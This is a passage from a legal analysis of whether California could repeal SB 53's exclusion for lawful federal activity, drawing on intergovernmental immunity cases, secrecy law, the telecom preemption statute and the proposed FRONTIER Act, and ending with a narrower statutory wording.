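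GEO argued that the Constitution protected it from the state's minimum wage law. Fletcher (2025), writing for a divided panel in *Nwauzor v. The GEO Group, Inc*, rejected the argument because the law applied to private employers generally, required nothing of federal officials and did not determine what work the detainees did. The federal government told the court that a state could not have set these wages if ICE had run the centre itself. Fletcher answered that GEO, a profit-making company, ran the centre and had designed the jobs, set the schedules and managed the payroll.

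GEO's contract also weakened its case because it required the company to obey state labour laws and to follow the strictest standard when standards conflicted. ICE required pay of "at least" $1 a day and had not objected when GEO sometimes paid up to $5. A higher state minimum therefore did not override any federal decision about pay.

Fletcher contrasted this with *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014), in which California had tried to set stricter standards for removing radioactive contamination from the Santa Susana Field Laboratory. The federal government had accepted responsibility for the clean-up and was using a contractor to do it. The Ninth Circuit held that California was regulating the federal government directly, because the state's law dictated how the contractor did the federal work itself.

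Judge Mark Bennett dissented in the wage case because he thought Washington was holding a federal facility to a higher standard than its own detention facilities, which did not have to pay detainees the minimum wage. The majority's position depended on comparing GEO with other private companies. The Washington Supreme Court had held that the exemption for government institutions covered no privately run detention centre, whether the company worked for the state or the federal government.

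Bennett's objection is serious. GEO's closest private competitors had to obey the same law, but the facility most like an immigration detention centre may be a state prison. Many general laws exempt the state's own agencies, so other cases could also depend on whether a court compares the contractor with private companies or with those agencies.

The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Nwauzor v. The GEO Group, Inc* in August 2025. Dissenting, Judge Patrick Bumatay warned that a state could now impair any federal policy as long as it regulated contractors instead of the government. That overstates the ruling, since the same court had struck down California's ban on detention centres three years earlier and Fletcher did not question that decision.

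GEO also claimed derivative sovereign immunity, a separate defence for contractors that do what the government has lawfully told them to do, but the panel rejected that too. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in a forced-labour case from Colorado that GEO could not immediately appeal a trial judge's rejection of its immunity defence, as Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* (2026) reported. A contractor that loses on this defence must therefore usually wait until the end of the case to appeal.

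### What decides these cases?

Most results depend on who has to obey the state law, whether it applies generally, and whether it lets the state block a federal decision.

| Case | Who had to obey? | Was the law general? | Could it block a federal decision? | Did the state win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson* (1920) | A federal employee | Yes | Yes, on who could drive | No |
| *Penn Dairies* (1943) | Milk sellers | Yes | No | Yes |
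| *Leslie Miller* (1956) | Builders | Yes | Yes, on whom to hire | No |
| *Public Utilities Commission* (1958) | Freight carriers | Yes | Yes, on negotiated rates | No |
| *North Dakota*, reporting (1990) | All who brought in liquor | Yes | No | Yes, 9–0 |
| *North Dakota*, labels (1990) | Suppliers to bases | The justices disagreed | The justices disagreed | Yes, 5–4 |
| *Washington* (2022) | Contractors at Hanford | No | No | No |
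| *Newsom* (2022) | Private detention companies | The court did not decide | Yes, on whom to hire | No, in a preliminary ruling |
| *Nwauzor* (2025) | Private employers | Yes, according to the majority | No | Yes |
| *CoreCivic* (2025) | Public bodies and detention companies | The court did not decide | Yes, on whom to hire | No |

A state's legal position is weakest when it tries to regulate a federal agency or employee directly. Companies rarely get the same protection from state law, even when they do important work for the government. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to treat contractors at national laboratories as part of the government for tax purposes. It reserved that status for organizations so closely tied to the government that nobody could realistically see the two as separate.

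A general law is safer than one aimed at federal work, but the builder's and freight cases show that it can still be invalid. A state can take control of a federal decision through a licence, approval requirement or ban that applies to everyone. Ordering compliance with state rules can have the same effect. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Court saw "no important difference" between such an order and a permit requirement if either lets the state dictate how a federal function is carried out.

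The more precisely a federal contract specifies how a contractor must do something, the more likely a state rule on the same subject is to override a federal decision. California's clean-up standards failed because the federal government was already directing the clean-up. Washington's minimum wage survived largely because ICE had left GEO free to pay more than $1.

Courts have upheld state rules that only gather information more readily than rules that control the work. The liquor reports are one example. In another, *United States v. California* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that federal law did not preempt a California law providing for state inspections of immigration detention centres. The inspections did not determine whether or where ICE could hold anyone. A reporting or inspection rule could still control the work if the contractor had to wait for the state's approval before continuing.

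The Supreme Court may soon clarify how far these principles go. GEO Group (2026) has asked it to review the minimum wage ruling, arguing that the appeals courts disagree about state regulation of federal contractors. On 18 May 2026, the justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, for the government's views (Law360, *The GEO Group, Inc., a Florida Corporation, Petitioner v. Ugochukwu Nwauzor*, 2026). A second GEO petition, against Washington's governor, reached the Court in July (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *The GEO Group, Inc., Petitioner v. Bob Ferguson, Governor of Washington*, 2026).

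If the Court takes either case, it could adopt Stevens's view that a neutral law regulating contractors never violates immunity. Contractors would then need Congress to protect them. It could instead adopt Brennan's view that substantial interference is enough to violate immunity, which would give companies with federal contracts a reason to challenge many more state laws.

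## Could a state remove the exclusion?

California could probably delete both carve-outs and still enforce most of SB 53 against developers that work for the federal government. It could not make a developer reveal classified information, and it would struggle to fine a developer for building what a federal agency had ordered. No court has ruled on this, so any answer is a prediction based on cases about other laws.

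If California repealed the exclusion, two protections for federal work would remain. Section 5(e) would still make the act give way to federal law, and developers could still redact published documents for national security reasons.

### Testing each duty

Repealing the exclusion would not discriminate against federal contractors, because a developer that sells to the Army would have the same duties as one that sells to a bank. Repeal would be harder to defend against a claim of direct regulation, the other half of the intergovernmental immunity test, because the Ninth Circuit may strike down a state law that controls a federal decision even if the law applies only to private companies.

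| Duty | Unclassified federal work | Classified work, or work an agency has specified |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | Safe | Safe, if the developer can rely on what it already knows |
| Publish a transparency report | Safe | Barred if federal law makes the model's existence secret, doubtful if only a contract does |
| Report critical safety incidents | Safe | Barred for classified facts |
| Protect whistleblowers | Safe | Barred for classified disclosures to uncleared officials, doubtful if an agency removes the employee |
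| Follow the developer's own framework | Safe | Doubtful, and probably barred if the developer could not have avoided the conflict |

Assessment is the legally safest duty because it takes place inside the company. Without the exclusion, a developer would have to consider what could happen if a federal agency let the developer's model run a cyberattack unsupervised. The developer could use its own tests and public information, and no state official would have to approve the sale. The duty would become legally doubtful only if the Attorney General argued that the developer should have refused to deliver the model until the agency explained its plans, because California would then be setting conditions on a federal purchase.

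Requiring developers to publish a report on an unclassified variant should also be lawful, for much the same reasons that all nine justices upheld North Dakota's liquor-reporting rule. A secret variant is different because SB 53 requires the developer to publish the report by the day of deployment. If the developer could not lawfully reveal that the variant existed, it could not lawfully deliver it either, and California would in effect have banned secret models. A court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the requirement there. If only a contract required secrecy, the result might depend on whether the agency had a real reason for the term or the developer had asked for it to avoid publicity.

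Repealing the exclusion would add little to incident reporting, since developers must already report a loss of control that injures someone. It would mainly add reports of harm from lawful operations, such as a planned cyberattack, but the facts would nearly always be classified.

The whistleblower rules govern how a private employer treats its staff, much like the minimum wage law that the Ninth Circuit upheld against GEO Group. They seem likely to survive a legal challenge if an engineer gives unclassified information to the Attorney General, or classified information to a federal inspector general who is cleared to receive it. Their application is more doubtful if a federal agency revokes her security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and a state court would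 be even less likely to review them. A state court might still ask why the company fired her instead of giving her unclassified work.

### When an agency orders the change

The duty to keep framework promises, which is enforced by a penalty, is the one most likely to conflict with a federal decision. If a developer has promised that all its models will refuse to help with biological weapons, and a federal laboratory orders a variant without those refusals for defensive research, section 5(d) now excuses the broken promise. If California repealed section 5(d), the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

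The developer would probably rely on *Boyle*, the case about the helicopter's escape hatch. Federal law lets people sue the government for some wrongs but protects its discretionary choices, including the choice of a military design. The Court in *Boyle* extended similar protection to manufacturers that carry out those choices. As the U.S. Supreme Court summarised the test in *Hencely*, a supplier has the defence if:

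- the United States approved precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the United States about the dangers they involved.

Each condition could be hard to apply to an AI model. The disputed OpenAI contract language about "minimal refusal rates" describes a result, so it may be closer to specifying an air conditioner's cooling capacity than the design of a hatch. A developer could hardly claim that an agency had specified an unintended change, such as Claude Gov's extra willingness to help. The warning condition would give developers a reason to tell agencies about test results they might prefer not to share. The defence generally does not cover off-the-shelf products, so it would not help a developer if the agency bought the ordinary commercial version.

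*Boyle* concerned a private suit for damages, so a court might not apply its test to a state penalty. But fining a company for following a federal specification would interfere with the federal government's choice at least as directly as a damages award would.

California's best reply would be that the developer created the conflict, because SB 53 lets each developer choose its promises and publish amendments to them. The developer could have written in its framework that models for government laboratories may have different safeguards, and then obeyed both the framework and the contract. That reply would fail if the agency had classified even the existence of such models, because the developer could not publish the amendment.

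California would have a much stronger case if nobody in the government had asked the developer to depart from its commitments. In *Hencely*, the Army found that Fluor, contrary to instructions, had supervised the bomber poorly, which let him walk around the base undetected for nearly an hour. A developer that skipped a promised test to meet a delivery date would be in a similar position, because the agency's wish for quick delivery would not be an order to skip the test.

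The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) describes the issue in *Hencely* as whether to extend *Boyle*. The Court declined to extend it, saying that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies, even if this indirectly burdens the federal government. The decision is the best recent support for applying SB 53's general duties to military suppliers, though the Court did not overrule the cases that stop states from controlling federal decisions.

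Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution gives the power to conduct combat operations exclusively to Congress and the President, so no state law may intrude on it. He also worried that Fluor, which planned to blame the military for admitting the bomber to the base, might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders at trial.

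To show in a penalty case under SB 53 that an operation posed a foreseeable risk, the Attorney General might need evidence of how the agency planned to use the model, which could include military secrets. The majority in *Hencely* did not think such difficulties justified barring every suit from a war zone. But a court could still exclude the secrets, and California might then be unable to prove its case.

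### Rules aimed only at military models

California would have a weaker legal case if it replaced the exclusion with a special reporting duty for models sold to the armed forces. Such a duty would single out federal work, as Washington's Hanford law did. Even if each report took only an hour to write, a military supplier would have a duty that a bank's supplier did not.

California could collect much of the same information through a general rule requiring a report on every version of a frontier model that the developer has deliberately made to refuse less often, whoever buys it. The rule would cover a version for a vaccine company as well as one for the government. A court might still ask whether such versions have any private customers in practice. Anthropic's Mythos 5 suggests that they could, since selected companies as well as government agencies had access to it.

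The exclusion also singles out federal work, but it does not discriminate against the government's suppliers because it lightens their burden. The rule against discrimination therefore allows California to keep the exclusion, but does not require it to.

### Classified information

Secrecy law protects some information that immunity might not. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court traced the President's authority to control access to national security information partly to the role of commander in chief. That authority therefore does not depend entirely on Congress. Congress has also made many unauthorised disclosures a crime. Federal security rules require contractors to get approval before they publish information about a classified contract, even if the information is unclassified.

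These rules limit what a developer can tell California, but the developer must still comply with the rest of SB 53. A developer that could not report an accident that happened on a classified network could still test the commercial version of the model for the same fault. If it found the fault, it could describe it without mentioning the military.

An agency might classify information about an accident to avoid embarrassment. Presidential rules have long forbidden this, but a state would have little chance of proving a violation because it would need access to the information to show that it was improperly classified.

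### The telephone records dispute

A federal statute further protects communications companies, and its history offers a close comparison with SB 53. In May 2006, USA Today reported that phone companies had helped the NSA collect records of Americans' calls. Officials in several states, including New Jersey and Maine, began investigating the companies, and the federal government sued to stop the investigations.

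In July 2007 Judge Vaughn Walker, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, refused to block the states' inquiries altogether. He rejected the intergovernmental immunity argument but left open whether the government could keep particular facts out as state secrets. The states had demanded information about specific intelligence work, which is more than SB 53 would demand even without its exclusion. One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that immunity alone would not prevent California from asking general questions about risk.

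The next year, Congress enacted *§ 1885b. Preemption* of the U.S. Code, which bars states from investigating an "electronic communication service provider's" alleged assistance to an intelligence agency, requiring disclosure of information about that assistance "through regulation or any other means", or imposing administrative sanctions for it. In 2009 Walker upheld the statute and ruled for the federal government in the state cases.

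Whether the statute covers an AI developer depends partly on what other services the company offers. The definitions, which the federal publishing site govinfo reproduces, apply to the whole title on protecting companies that assist the government. The companies they cover include telephone carriers, providers of electronic communication services and companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. Google almost certainly qualifies because it runs Gmail. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that their public chatbots process users' data over the internet and therefore count as remote computing services.

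California could answer that Congress had surveillance in mind, and that supplying a language model to analysts is unrelated to carrying messages. The statute's wording weighs against that argument, because it defines assistance to include giving access to information or facilities "or another form of assistance". A company that qualified through the service it offers the public might therefore also be protected when it supplies a model on a separate classified network. No reported decision seems to have settled this question for an AI developer.

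The statute would still leave California considerable room to regulate. It covers only help to the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, the CIA and the intelligence branches of the armed forces, so help to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or an army logistics unit falls outside it. US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, is not formally part of the intelligence community either. The statute restricts investigations, disclosure and sanctions, so a general duty to assess risks internally could survive even for a model used by the NSA, though California would have difficulty checking whether the developer had complied.

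### Federal action against state AI laws

The federal government has begun to challenge state AI laws, but SB 53 has not been its main target. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Justice Department to set up a litigation task force. The Attorney General did so in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, and complained there of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the group's main job is to challenge state AI laws.

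Its best-known case concerns Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. This was the only state law that Trump's order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law sets disclosure, reporting and prevention requirements for AI products used in services such as mortgage lending and hiring. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

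The government's argument in the Colorado case would not transfer easily to SB 53. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the government alleges Colorado's law violates the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorising discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. SB 53 has no comparable provision. But the Justice Department also said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security". Officials who say that about a law covering mortgage software would surely say it about a law requiring reports on military models.

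As of early December 2026, neither the federal government nor any developer appears to have sued to block SB 53. The closest case concerns a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A trial judge refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law advances an important interest in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). xAI argues, among other things, that the law unconstitutionally compels speech. If it wins on that ground, developers could raise a similar objection to SB 53's transparency reports, whoever their customers are.

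Congress could do more than the task force because it can displace a state law that is otherwise constitutional. Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released their draft of the proposed three-year block on state laws in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but argued that it should not pass without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

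The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) named California's training-data law and part of its law on watermarking AI content among those the draft would displace. The revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), targets SB 53 more directly. It would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

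California could argue that the word "new" exempts duties already in force, though the summary weakens that argument. Deleting the exclusion after the bill became law would be harder to defend, because it would give developers something new to assess. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. The whistleblower rules might also survive, because the areas listed in the summary do not include protection against retaliation. Their survival would matter because the bill has no whistleblower channel of its own, which ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises.

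The FRONTIER Act contains the same exclusion for "lawful activity of the Federal Government". It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the exclusion would prevent a suspension based on danger from lawful military use. If the bill passed, neither state nor federal frontier law would require developers to assess that danger.

In one respect, the bill would reveal more about military models than SB 53 does. It counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and the report would go to a federal official, who could have a security clearance.

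LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a separate bill in September that would also override state AI laws. The Senate bill would require companies to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block some releases, but the senators had not yet published a text.

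### Prudence or surrender?

Defenders of the exclusion can argue that it keeps California out of a lawsuit it might lose. The limits on state power over contractors are uncertain, and three justices in *Hencely* would have protected combat operations more strongly than the majority did. Requiring reports on military operations would give the federal task force a more sympathetic case than it has now. SB 53's severability clause should save the rest of the act if California lost, but the litigation could take years and discourage other states.

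Supporters of the exclusion can also defend it without relying on the Constitution. State officials usually lack the clearances and military expertise to judge an operation, and few would want companies to report successful attacks as catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act offers some support for this argument. Its sponsors included the exclusion even though they had no constitutional need for it, since intergovernmental immunity does not restrain Congress. They may have thought it sensible policy, or simply copied the states' definition.

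The opposing argument is that California gave up information it was entitled to demand. The exclusion covers every federal agency, including civilian ones whose work is not secret, and it applies whether or not an assessment would reveal a secret or obstruct an agency. If the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a model to study a dangerous pathogen on an unclassified network, and did not object to the developer publishing its safety tests, SB 53 would still not require the developer to assess the danger from that lawful work. Section 5(e) already makes the act give way where the Constitution protects the agency.

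This second view describes the wording more accurately. The exclusion goes well beyond the constitutional limits, and little in the case law suggests that a state must leave internal risk assessments out of a general safety law. But the information California gave up is probably less valuable than the exclusion's breadth implies, because developers often cannot see how agencies use their models, and the details that would matter most are often classified. The best case for repeal rests on unclassified work and general tests of government variants, not on learning about military operations.

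### A narrower wording

The present exclusion covers risks based on where they come from, but immunity depends on what a state orders someone to do. A state may be free to require a private assessment of a military risk even if it cannot require the developer to publish the result. It would be more precise to remove lawful federal activity from the definition's exceptions and limit the duties themselves where immunity applies.

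California could amend SB 53 to say that it does not regulate federal agencies, require developers to disclose anything that federal law forbids them to disclose, or penalise them for following a specification that an agency imposed in writing. It could limit this last protection to developers that had warned the agency about known dangers, as the final condition of the *Boyle* test requires. A secrecy term in a contract would suspend the duty to publish only if the agency, not the developer, had required the term for a stated reason.

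The developer in the pathogen example would then have to assess its model and publish the results. A developer whose model escaped control on a classified network would have to examine the fault, but could omit classified details from anything it told the state. If an agency had ordered a variant with fewer refusals, the developer could supply it without paying a fine, but would still have to assess whether someone might steal and misuse it.

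This wording would make developers assess lawful attacks as well as accidents. If legislators thought that went too far, they could add an exception for harm that a federal agency lawfully intends to cause. The act would then cover damage from a model that did not follow its orders, but not the planned deaths of enemy soldiers. Immunity probably does not require this exception, so adding it would be a policy choice. The legislature would also have to say whether "intends" includes civilian deaths that commanders expected and lawfully accepted but did not want.

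California could also require a developer to tell the Office of Emergency Services each time it relied on one of these limits, as far as federal law allowed. The notice would not have to name the agency or describe the model. A developer that could not lawfully send this notice could instead keep a record for five years, as SB 53 already requires for redacted passages. State officials would then know how many assessments or disclosures developers had withheld for federal reasons, except where the number itself was secret.
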